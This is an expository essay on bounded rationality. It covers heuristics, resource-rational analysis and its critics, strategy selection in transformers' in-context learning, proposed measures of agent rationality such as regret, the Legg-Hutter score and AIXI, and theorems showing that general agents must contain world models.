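Suppose a cue's true weight is 1, and a small sample gives an unbiased estimate of it with a standard error of 2. Using the estimate adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error. Ignoring the cue treats its weight as 0, which is off by 1 and adds only 1² = 1. With 16 times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.5. Using the estimate then adds only 0.25, so it becomes better to use the cue than to ignore it.

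Gigerenzer and his colleagues have identified a shortage of data as a reason for simplicity, one that theories about the effort of computation leave out. This reason doesn't depend on the effort of thinking, because an infinitely fast computer that ran the same regression on the same cases would still predict new cases worse than take-the-best did.

But their result doesn't show that ignoring information is the best policy. In the example, an agent could multiply the first estimate by 0.2 before using it. This adds 0.8 to the expected error, less than either using the estimate in full or ignoring it. Bayesian inference makes this kind of correction automatically if the prior gives small weights a high probability. Take-the-best beat a regression with no such prior, so the contest isn't evidence against perfect inference as a standard. However, an agent without a good prior may not know whether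 to multiply by 0.2 or by 0.9, and ignoring weak cues is then a reasonable and very easy policy.

The two schools sometimes arrive at the same heuristic. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer method that searches for the best way to choose among bets when looking up each possible payoff takes effort. When stakes were low and one outcome was much more probable than the rest, the method found a heuristic that psychologists hadn't described before. The chooser looks only at what each bet pays for the most probable outcome, and takes the first bet that pays enough. This combines take-the-best with satisficing. A later experiment found that people use this heuristic, specifically in the kinds of decisions for which it is best. This supports resource-rational analysis more strongly than explaining an already known bias would, because the calculation came before the observation.

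### From a method to a claim about people

Resource-rational analysis starts from the assumption that people use their limited resources nearly as well as they can. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev, in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, complains that this assumption is sometimes treated as a conclusion. He points to their statement that "people's decision-mechanisms appear to be surprisingly resource-rational". Lieder (2020) goes further in a summary of his own research, presenting the work on anchoring as a refutation of the view that people are fundamentally irrational.

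Rahnev argues that the procedure can't support such conclusions. A researcher who keeps revising the assumed limits will usually find some that make the observed behaviour look rational. For example, people give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states outright. They may be making the best decisions they can with a distorted sense of probability, or they may perceive the probabilities more accurately and use them badly. Rahnev would accept a claim about rationality only from a model that fixes each person's limits in advance and leaves nothing to adjust, and he says very few papers test one. He also notes that people fall short of the optimum even in laboratory tasks, which are very simple.

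In the simplified anchoring model, almost any amount of adjustment is optimal at some cost per step, so a researcher can fit almost any result by choosing the cost. Adjusting 52% of the way is optimal if each step costs 1 point, and adjusting 77% of the way is optimal if each step costs half a point. The model becomes testable when the researcher holds the cost fixed and changes something else. For example, if the cost stays at 1 point and the penalty for errors doubles, someone who adjusted 52% of the way should now adjust 77%.

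Lieder and Griffiths concede most of this. They say that even if people were resource-rational, their method couldn't prove it, and that its successes show only that the assumption is useful. They recommend measuring limits independently, for example by testing memory or measuring how fast nerves conduct signals. Where that isn't possible, they would judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't designed to explain. But they admit that researchers often estimate the limits from the same behaviour they want to explain. They also admit that unsuccessful analyses may be going unpublished, though they have seen no evidence of it.

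One of their replies makes the theory harder to test. Other critics had listed everyday lapses of memory and judgment, and Lieder and Griffiths answer that single mistakes are not evidence against the theory, because a heuristic only has to do well on average across a person's life. This follows from their formula. But outside the laboratory nobody can compute that average, because nobody can list all the situations in a person's life, let alone those that shaped human evolution. Rahnev draws the same conclusion but still thinks the method is worth using, because people adapt roughly to their limits. Almost everyone sprints for 60 metres and jogs for 1,000, and measuring how fast muscles tire helps to explain this even if nobody jogs at exactly the best pace.

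Another commentary, by Christopher Bates, Robert Jacobs and the psychologist Chris Sims (not the economist who developed rational inattention), would allow only one kind of cost, the capacity of an information channel. Lieder and Griffiths reply that this works for limits on what a mind can represent but not for limits on how much it can compute. The combination locks in the discussion of information costs illustrate the difference, since two searches that yield the same number of bits can take very different amounts of work.

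### Choosing what to represent

Davis instead objects that researchers usually take for granted how a person represents a task. They write down a Bayesian model of the task, work out its ideal answer and then look for the best way to approximate that answer.

One way to predict where a shopper will walk next is to assume that they have a goal, such as buying ingredients for hamburgers, and infer it from their route so far. Another is to remember the routes that shoppers usually take, without considering goals. Remembered routes are quick to use but don't help in an airport, while knowing that someone likes hamburgers helps in both places but takes more work to apply. Which method is better depends on how much time and memory you have, how many shoppers you have watched, and where you will need to make predictions next.

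The best representation and the best method of inference also depend on each other. Davis points out that one method may become infeasible as one feature of a problem grows, while another method becomes infeasible as a different feature grows. A researcher who fixes the representation and then looks for the best number of samples has searched only some of the possible combinations of representation and method. The choice of sampling method is also hard to defend, because a mind able to run the Metropolis algorithm could use the same operations to run several others.

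Unlike Gigerenzer, Davis wants more optimisation, with representations and methods optimised together. Lieder and Griffiths's general theory allows for this. They have a formula for ranking whole minds as well as one for single heuristics, and they describe work that derives the best way to represent prices, colours or the contents of working memory. Davis's criticism therefore applies mainly to models like the one for anchoring, which fix a representation and a sampling method and optimise only the number of steps.

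### Memorising and generalising in transformers

Researchers can enlarge a neural network and see what changes, which they can't do with a human brain. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies the same style of explanation to transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. It studies in-context learning, in which a trained network picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

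The researchers trained small transformers on three artificial problems. In the first, the network receives a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. In the second, it receives inputs and outputs of an unknown linear function and predicts the next output. In the third, it receives labelled items and labels a noisy copy of one of them. For each problem, the researchers generated a fixed number of tasks, such as 64 urns with different mixtures of colours, and drew all the training sequences from those tasks.

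A network could handle such sequences in two ways, both using Bayes' rule but with different priors. A memorising predictor's prior covers only the training urns, and it infers which one the balls are coming from. A generalising predictor's prior covers every possible urn.

Suppose the network was trained on only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and is now given 52 red and 48 blue balls from a new urn. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. The generalising predictor gives it a 52% chance. But the memorising predictor does better on sequences from the training urns. After four red balls and one blue from the first urn, it gives red a 79% chance, close to the true 80%, while the generalising predictor gives red a 71% chance.

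Earlier researchers had found that networks don't always memorise their training tasks, even though training rewards accuracy on those tasks. Networks trained on many tasks tend to generalise. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network often generalises at first and then switches to memorising as training continues.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. After N steps of training, their model gives the log odds of memorising over generalising as

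η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure each predictor's complexity as the length of its shortest program. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the researchers compressed the code and data for each predictor with several standard programs and took the smallest result. The memorising predictor is more complex because it stores every urn. The model predicts that the network's output will mix the two predictors' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising predictor's.

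Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Memorising has an advantage in loss, ΔL, that counts for more as training goes on, so the network eventually switches to memorising. If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving ΔL each quadruple the time to the switch. Adding tasks increases the complexity of memorising and reduces its advantage, so the time to the switch should grow faster than the number of tasks. The experiments confirmed this, although the last two measured switches strayed from the predicted curve.

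The model has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ, which the researchers fitted to the networks' predictions under some training conditions and then tested on others. Across 72 variations in network size, input length and task size, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in the linear problem, and its answers matched the network's 92% of the time in the labelling problem. In the urn problem, its rank correlation with the network's predictions was 0.97. The fit got worse when the researchers removed the assumptions about complexity or the diminishing effect of training.

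This is a much more demanding test than fitting one penalty to one bias, and it meets part of Rahnev's demand, because the model predicted behaviour in conditions that weren't used to fit it. The penalty for complexity is still inferred from the networks' behaviour rather than from a separate measurement of what they can store. But it changes with network width as expected, since wider networks have a smaller β and memorise more.

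Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their work. Their problems allow only two serious strategies, while other tasks have at least four. They tested the model's predictions only on sequences from the training tasks. The length of a compressed program may also be a poor guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to learn.

The good fit also doesn't show that a network makes the best possible use of its size. The model describes which of two strategies a network trained in the usual way will follow, but training the same network differently might produce better predictions. Extra training that makes a network switch to memorising improves its predictions for the training urns but worsens them for new urns, so whether that training is worthwhile depends on which urns the network will be used on.

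## What a scale of rationality would have to measure

A large neural network that uses its size poorly can still predict better than a small one that uses its size as well as possible. A scale of rationality could therefore measure either how close an agent comes to the ideal or how well it uses the resources it has.

### Two quantities

A thermostat may run the best program its hardware can hold, even though it only switches the heating on and off. An inefficient program on a huge computer may be far from the best program for that computer and still outperform almost everything else.

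In the earlier example of an agent with three procedures, a faster machine brings a program closer to perfect rationality but leaves it further behind the best program for its hardware. With the uniform deadline, running the medium procedure alone earns 0.25, and no program on that machine does better. On a machine four times faster, the same program earns 0.44, but the best program earns 0.58. A perfectly rational agent would earn at least 0.7.

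An agent's shortfall from the ideal is the sum of two gaps:

ideal − agent = (ideal − best program for the machine) + (best program for the machine − agent)

If the ideal is 0.7, the program on the faster machine falls short by 0.26, of which 0.12 is due to the machine and 0.14 to the program. The total matters most for safety analysis, because the harm an agent can do depends on what it achieves, not on how efficiently it does so. The gap due to the program matters for forecasting, because if it is large, the agent could become much more capable without new hardware.

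### Do ideal standards apply to limited agents?

Philosophers disagree about which of these quantities should be called "rationality". Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (2023) describes a weak and a strong version of the case for taking limits into account. In the weak version, ideal and bounded rationality are separate assessments, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. In the strong version, there is only one kind of rationality, and it depends on the agent's limits. One argument for the strong version is that nobody posits a special sense of "ought" in which a person ought to lift a five-ton boulder, so there is no reason to posit one for inferences that no person could draw. Thorstad leans towards the strong version but does not rule out the weak one.

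Even the strong version needs a standard. The philosopher Robert Pasnau would first describe the most perfect state humans can reach, then decide how much of it to expect in everyday life. Thorstad prefers a standard that applies directly to each belief or way of thinking, such as being as accurate as your limits allow. He cites Julia Staffel for a version that requires as much coherence as possible, a requirement that makes sense only if coherence comes in degrees.

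Jennifer Carr objects that there is no principled way to decide which limits excuse an agent. Slow thinking seems to be an excuse, while overconfidence does not. Thorstad answers that we should excuse only limits set by the agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the features that stay constant over time and across tasks. Your working memory capacity is part of your architecture, but forgetting your partner's birthday isn't. Read literally, this test would excuse too much in a language model whose weights no longer change, because every bias stored in them is constant too.

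Carr's problem affects only the second quantity. An agent's distance from the ideal doesn't depend on which limits we excuse, so we can do safety analysis without settling the dispute.

### Four requirements

Measuring distance from the ideal requires a fixed goal, because any behaviour is ideal for some goal. The factory operator who stops the machine only when the warning light is off would be doing very well if the goal were to waste money. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes an index that compares a policy with models of an agent pursuing a given goal at every level of competence. On this index, the worst possible policy for the goal can score as high as the best. That is reasonable for detecting whether behaviour is accidental, but a scale of rationality has to put the two policies at opposite ends.

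The scale also needs a consistent ordering. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A has to rank above C. Head-to-head contests don't guarantee this, since A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A.

Equal steps along the scale should represent equal amounts of whatever the scale measures, so that a rise from 10 to 20 means as much as a rise from 80 to 90. The parameter β doesn't meet this requirement unless the agents share a scale of utility. Finally, an outsider should be able to measure an agent's position on the scale from its behaviour, because the inner workings of a large neural network are hard to interpret.

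### Resources used

The simplest thing a scale of rationality could measure is computing power. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) study agents that choose a sequence of actions and repeat it forever. They define an agent's "rationality level" as the length of that sequence, and first assume that agents always use their full level.

Under this assumption, a higher level can be a handicap. Suppose an agent wins a round by making the same choice as an opponent who alternates between heads and tails. A level-2 agent can win every round by alternating too. A level-3 agent wins exactly half of the rounds whatever sequence it repeats, because the opponent plays heads as often as tails at each position in the agent's sequence.

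Li and Deng then let agents use less than their full power, which removes the handicap. But the level now sets only an upper limit on how complex the agent's behaviour can be. A level-1,000 agent may repeat heads forever, and someone watching it couldn't tell that it was capable of anything else.

### Degree of incoherence

A second candidate measures how badly an agent's beliefs break the laws of probability. Perfect rationality remains the standard, and an index of incoherence shows how far a real reasoner departs from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this approach among the responses to Savage's problem about the digits of π and credits it to Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, among others. A simple version divides the amount a bookmaker could be certain of winning from the agent by the amount staked, so that doubling every bet doesn't double the score.

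Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. It will pay 70 cents for a €1 bet on rain and 50 cents for a €1 bet on no rain. Exactly one bet will win, so the agent is certain to lose 20 cents. Dividing this loss by the €2 in total prizes gives an index of 0.10. Another agent is 95% sure of a theorem, so it will sell a €1 bet on the theorem for 95 cents. Because the theorem is true, the agent is certain to lose 5 cents on a €1 prize, and its index is 0.05.

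The "amount staked" could also mean the sum of the most that the agent could lose on each bet. For the first agent this is €1.20, which gives an index of 0.17. The second agent could lose only the 5 cents that it does lose, so its index is 1, the worst possible. This reverses the ranking of the two agents under the first definition.

A low index doesn't show that an agent knows anything. An agent could give a probability of 0.5 to each of 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions and treat the answers as independent. (It couldn't give 0.5 to everything, because the chances of the horses in a three-horse race would then add up to 1.5.) This agent would be perfectly coherent, but its probabilities wouldn't help anyone tell which answers are right. A good weather forecaster who gives rain 0.92 and no rain 0.10 is slightly incoherent, with an index of 0.01, but is much more useful to anyone deciding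 whether to take an umbrella.

### Regret

Regret is the gap between what an agent achieves and what the best possible policy would have achieved. In the factory example, never stopping the machine costs €10 a day and the best policy costs €6.85, so the regret is €3.15 a day.

The best policy here can use only the warning light. An operator who could see the faults directly would pay €1 a day. Compared with that operator, a perfect Bayesian who sees only the light has a regret of €5.85 a day, even though it reasons correctly. Anyone who uses regret to measure rationality therefore has to decide what the ideal competitor knows.

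Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compare the agent with a competitor that knows how the environment works. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards. In their theory, the true value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes the action and then behaves perfectly. An action is perfectly rational if no other has a higher true value, and any other action incurs a loss equal to the difference between its true value and the highest one available. They measure an agent's irrationality by adding up these losses over everything it does, and call the total its expected rational value risk.

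For example, suppose the best first move is worth 10 and the agent's move is worth 8. Its second move loses another 3, so it finishes with 5. The losses of 2 and 3 add up to the agent's regret of 5. Splitting up the regret this way shows which decisions caused it.

The true values are usually unknown where developers deploy the agent. Qian and colleagues therefore consider the same measure in training and ask how far the two results can differ. Part of the difference comes from changes in the environment, and the rest from how well the agent generalises from limited training. Their upper limit on the first part includes a term that grows with the square of the number of steps, so the limit may be very loose for long tasks. In experiments on two small simulated tasks, changes in the environment made the agents less rational, while training them on varied versions of the environment helped.

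This measure doesn't distinguish ignorance from bad reasoning. An analyst can use it to estimate what an agent will achieve, but not to explain why the agent falls short.

### Scoring an agent in every environment

A low regret in one environment is compatible with failure everywhere else. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

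Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment determines what earns a reward, and the agent has to discover what that is.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight to favour agents that apply Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The weights fall so steeply with complexity that improving V by 0.01 in a 10-bit environment adds more to the score than going from complete failure to perfection in a 17-bit one.

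Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. The program records which actions have led to reward after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It learns something in a great many environments, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well a human would score.

AIXI, the idealised agent whose prior gives environments these same weights, gets the highest possible score. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it makes observations and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI therefore combines perfect inference and perfect choice with a particular prior. No computer can run it. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program can even produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's action. For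 any chosen margin, however, such a program does exist for some agent whose expected reward is within that margin of AIXI's.

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl after its limits on time (t) and program length (l). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains the basic idea, which is to run every program of at most l bits for at most time t and use the best output. To make the outputs comparable, each program must also estimate its own future reward. AIXItl considers only programs for which it has found a proof of limited length that they never overestimate this reward.

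According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, after a long initial search for proofs, AIXItl takes time proportional to 2ˡ × t for each decision, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time each program can run. If programs can be up to 100 bits long, about 12 characters of text, and each runs for one second, a single decision takes roughly 4 × 10²² years. AIXItl does at least as well as any program within these limits that has a suitable proof, so with large limits it would be extremely capable, but also extremely wasteful.

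### A lookup table and a bad prior

Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't matter how an agent produces its actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider an agent that follows a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps and then repeats one action forever. If later rewards count for less and less, a long enough table brings the agent's score as close to AIXI's as you like. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 50 steps needs about 10⁵⁰ entries, too many for anyone to compute.

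For safety purposes, a high score for the table is correct until its entries run out, because up to that point it does exactly what AIXI would do. A test that ended before step k couldn't distinguish the two.

On a scale with AIXI at the top, there is no best computable agent, because none reaches AIXI's score and a long enough table can beat any of them. Dovetail's *Ideal agent*, a reference page on the theory of agents, raises this possibility and compares it to the lack of a largest fraction below π. On a particular finite machine, however, some program has to be the best.

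Leike and Hutter's other examples concern an agent with unlimited speed and a bad prior. Suppose that AIXI's prior gives a high probability to an environment that gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from a certain policy. Until then, this environment looks like an ordinary one. AIXI will keep to the policy as long as it expects more than some small threshold of reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never gets any evidence that the penalty isn't real.

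If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will also get a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. An agent can therefore make perfect inferences from its prior and still do worse than random guessing, and thinking faster wouldn't help it.

### Comparing an agent with other programs

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, has proposed measures that compare an agent with other programs instead of with an ideal. For a given goal and prior, the agent's intelligence is

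log₂ (1 / P), where P is the probability that a randomly drawn program does at least as well

Shorter programs are more likely to be drawn. If the probability P of drawing a program at least as good as the agent is 1/1,024, the agent's intelligence is 10 bits. Each additional bit halves P, though the gain in reward may be large or tiny.

Kosoy's measure of agency applies even when nobody knows the agent's goal. One version is

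agency = max [ length of the shortest program that does at least as well − length of the description of the goal and prior ], over all goals and priors

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the measure subtracts the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function. Without this subtraction, a machine that carried out a long list of random actions would count as an excellent agent whose goal is to follow exactly that list. A thermostat scores low because its policy fits in a short program, so the term from which the complexity is subtracted can't be large.

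Unfortunately, a program that searches through every possible plan can also be short. It would be impossibly slow, but the formula ignores time, so a highly capable agent may get a low score because such a program would do as well. For that reason, Kosoy treats this version as a toy model and expects a realistic one to account for computation time.

### Agents with different strengths

| Measure | Unit | What someone must choose first | Can an outsider measure it from behaviour? | Example of a misleading result |
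| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resources used | Seconds, bytes or sequence length | Which resource to count | No, because an agent can use less than it has | A wasteful program ranks above an efficient one that achieves more |
| Degree of incoherence | Sure loss per euro staked | What counts as the stake | Yes, if the agent accepts bets | An agent with no knowledge gets a perfect score |
| Regret | Reward or money | The goal, the environment and what the ideal competitor knows | Only if the best achievable result is known | A perfect reasoner may look irrational because it lacks information |
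| Average score (Legg–Hutter) | Weighted reward | The weights on environments | Only roughly, from a sample of environments | A brilliant specialist scores close to zero |
| Rarity among programs (Kosoy) | Bits | The goal, the prior and how to draw programs | Only roughly | A short but impossibly slow program lowers a capable agent's score |

Regret and the average score come closest to what safety analysis needs, because both measure what an agent achieves. To cover more than one task, both need weights, and nothing about the agents being compared determines what those weights should be. Suppose a chess specialist scores 0.95 at chess and 0.05 at driving, while a generalist scores 0.60 at each. The specialist has the higher average if chess gets more than about 61% of the weight, and the generalist does if chess gets less.

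You could try to avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No agent ranks above AIXI by this rule, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want AIXI to drive your car, since a system built for driving starts with far more knowledge of roads. Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, no policy has a superior. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads them into that situation, then rewards the first agent's action forever and punishes the second's. Another environment does the opposite, so the rule can't rank even AIXI above an agent that does nothing.

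The same difficulty arises within a single task. *From Grind to Grasp* proposes comparing systems across a range of work budgets and ranking one above another only if it can reach every level of performance the other reaches without doing more work than the other. One chess engine might win 60% of its games with a second per move and 70% with a minute, while another wins 40% and 90%. Neither ranks above the other unless someone decides how much each time limit matters.

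*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's formula as one member of a family that allows any non-negative weights. Even Legg and Hutter's own weights, like AIXI's prior, depend on the choice of computer. Leike and Hutter show that, with a suitable choice, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice to matter little, since changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. Requiring ordinary programs to stay short on the new computer would not prevent such a score, because with a threshold of 0.001 in the threat example, those programs need only about ten extra bits.

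A score that weights environments by simplicity is also a poor guide to danger. Deep Blue's low score is a fair measure of its generality, but a system that could only break into power stations would score just as low. For safety analysis, the weights should reflect the harm being studied. If analysts can't agree on the weights, a list of separate scores is more informative than any average.

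## What an agent's competence implies about its knowledge of the world

Regret compares an agent with the best possible policy for one goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison for a family of goals. They prove that an agent that meets a minimum standard on every goal in the family must have learned a good approximation of how its environment works. Because the standard applies to each goal separately, they don't have to decide how to weight the goals.

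Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a model of the world, because an agent can respond to the world directly. If Richens and colleagues are right, a sufficiently general agent does need such a model.

### Failure rate and goal depth

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action in a state, each possible next state has a fixed probability. A world model is any approximation of these probabilities.

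A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, in which case the agent only has to complete one. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose the repair takes five steps, each of which works 90% of the time. If the robot looks for an engineer instead, it has a 70% chance of finding one before the shift ends, but it doesn't have time to try both. The best policy is to look for the engineer. A robot that attempts the repair succeeds only 59% of the time, which is 84% of the best achievable rate.

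The definition of a bounded agent uses the same ratio:

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best achievable probability of success), for every goal of depth n or less

Here δ is the failure rate and n is the goal depth. The robot that attempts the repair falls 16% short of the best policy, so it meets the standard only if δ is at least 0.16. Hard goals don't count against an agent, because the standard compares it with the best possible policy. If no policy could succeed more than 2.2% of the time, an agent that succeeds 2% of the time still meets the standard for δ = 0.1.

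A δ of 0 means the agent chooses perfectly, and a δ of 1 places no requirement on its choices. Depth is the number of sub-goals, so it differs from the time horizons that researchers measure in hours for AI systems.

### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose you want to know the probability P that pressing a stalled machine's restart button works, but you can only watch what the robot does. You give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can move left first and then press the button on ten occasions with at most k successes, or move right first and then do the same with more than k successes. Its first move commits it to one of these options. You raise k from 0 until the robot switches from right to left.

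If P is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A perfect agent therefore moves right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. Dividing the switch point, 7, by ten gives an estimate of 0.7 for P. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only at values of k where choosing the worse side keeps it within its failure rate.

| Failure rate δ | Possible switch points | Possible estimates of P | Largest error Theorem 1 allows |
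| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 5 to 9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.46 |

Each attempt contains two sub-goals: pressing the button on a stalled machine and getting the required result. The first move adds one more, so a goal with ten attempts has depth 21. You can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome without looking inside the agent.

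### The error bound

Theorem 1 states how accurate the recovered probability P̂ must be, for any deterministic agent and any n above 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, this gives:

| δ | n | (n − 1)(1 − δ) | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 90 | 0.07 |

The bound depends on the agent only through (n − 1)(1 − δ). An agent that achieves a tenth of the best success probability on goals of depth 101 must therefore know roughly as much as one that achieves nine tenths on goals of depth 11. This is because totals over many attempts are easy to predict. When P is 0.5, the chance of more than 30 successes in 50 attempts is about 6%, so even an agent with δ = 0.9 can't bet on that outcome.

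This product could measure how much knowledge an agent's competence guarantees, but not how useful the agent is. The formula is loose for very good agents. At depth 101, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0 reduces the limit only from 0.075 to 0.071, even though a perfect agent's switch point is the median number of successes in 50 attempts, which determines P to within about 0.02.

An agent can also meet the standard on these bets while ignoring rare events. With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, it can act as if outcomes with a probability below about 1.5% never happen, which is a serious gap if one of those outcomes is a catastrophe.

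### Goals one step ahead

Theorem 2 covers goals that the agent has to achieve with its first action. Even an agent that is perfect at these goals need not know any of the probabilities. It must pick the action most likely to reach each target, but it would make the same choice whether the best action worked 90% of the time and the next best 80%, or 2% and 1%. To prove that the agent's choices don't constrain any of the probabilities, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then perfect for one-step goals, whatever the probabilities are.

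The short horizon is only part of the reason, because one-step goals without lotteries also give the agent nothing of known probability to compare the outcome with. The long goals in Theorem 1 create such comparisons by varying k. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead lets the agent choose between betting on an outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, which works even for predictions one step ahead. If the agent prefers betting on the restart button to a lottery that wins 60% of the time, but not to one that wins 70% of the time, it is treating P as between 0.6 and 0.7.

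### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. Using goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04.

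Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case regret δ was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee about it. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents whose average regret was low.

But these agents planned with explicit models learned from experience. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't show that agents designed without one will acquire one. Much of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and a probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average.

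### Agents that toss a coin

The most surprising cases of Theorem 1 depend on the assumption that the agent is deterministic. Suppose an agent has only two actions and always chooses between them by tossing a coin. Its first move puts it on the better side of each bet half the time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that moving at random is as good as any plan for the rest of the goal, because the agent has unlimited time to return to the machine and press the button again. This trivial behaviour therefore achieves at least half of the best possible success probability on every one of these bets, at any depth.

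Cifuentes proves a version of the theorem for agents that randomise, but it requires δ to be below 0.5. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, this version limits the error to 0.12 instead of 0.07. It gives no guarantee for a randomising agent with δ = 0.9. Other goals might force such an agent to learn about its environment, but nobody has proved this.

The coin-tossing agent also shows that depth is a poor measure of planning. A bet of depth 101 requires one well-informed decision at the start, followed by 50 attempts that need no plan. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if goals penalised delay, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

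Much simpler goals can reveal the same probabilities. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row, but would choose three failures in a row over one success. Then P is greater than (1 − P)⁴ and less than (1 − P)³, so it lies between 0.28 and 0.32. Cifuentes proves that, for deterministic agents, goals of this kind with only two sequences each give an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in Theorem 1.

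### Good on average

A guarantee for every goal is hard to establish for a real system. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average over the test bets, and allows it to randomise. If N is the number of attempts in each bet and δ̄ is the average regret, then

average error ≤ t/√N + δ̄/c + a term that shrinks like 1/N

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), and γ can be any number between 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.1, the first two terms add up to about 0.39 for 50 attempts and 0.17 for 5,000. More attempts shrink t/√N but leave δ̄/c unchanged.

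An agent with low average regret can have a wrong model, however long its goals are. Suppose P is 0.5, each bet involves 1,000 attempts, and the agent switches at 600 successes instead of 500. It bets badly at about a tenth of the values of k, and its average regret is about 0.09. Yet the estimate of P recovered from its choices is 0.6. This agent fails the worst-case standard for any δ noticeably below 1, because some of its bets have almost no chance of winning. Replacing that standard with average regret, which developers could realistically test, therefore weakens what can be concluded about the agent's model.

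Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. Suppose two corridors look identical, but turning left leads to the exit 75% of the time in one and 25% of the time in the other. An agent that doesn't remember which corridor it entered has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret on these bets is one third. To have low regret, an agent must therefore remember enough to distinguish situations that call for opposite bets.

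### Adapting to a changed environment

An earlier theorem, from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns agents that face changes in the environment instead of new goals. The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that doesn't affect the facts it is about. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and the agent adapts its decision rule. By mixing two changes in different proportions, one can find the proportion at which the agent's decision flips, much as one can find a switch point by raising k.

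If the agent adapts perfectly to all such changes, its decisions determine a causal model of everything that influences its utility, except in some finely balanced cases. If its regret is small, the model's errors are at most roughly proportional to the regret, though the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with small regret.

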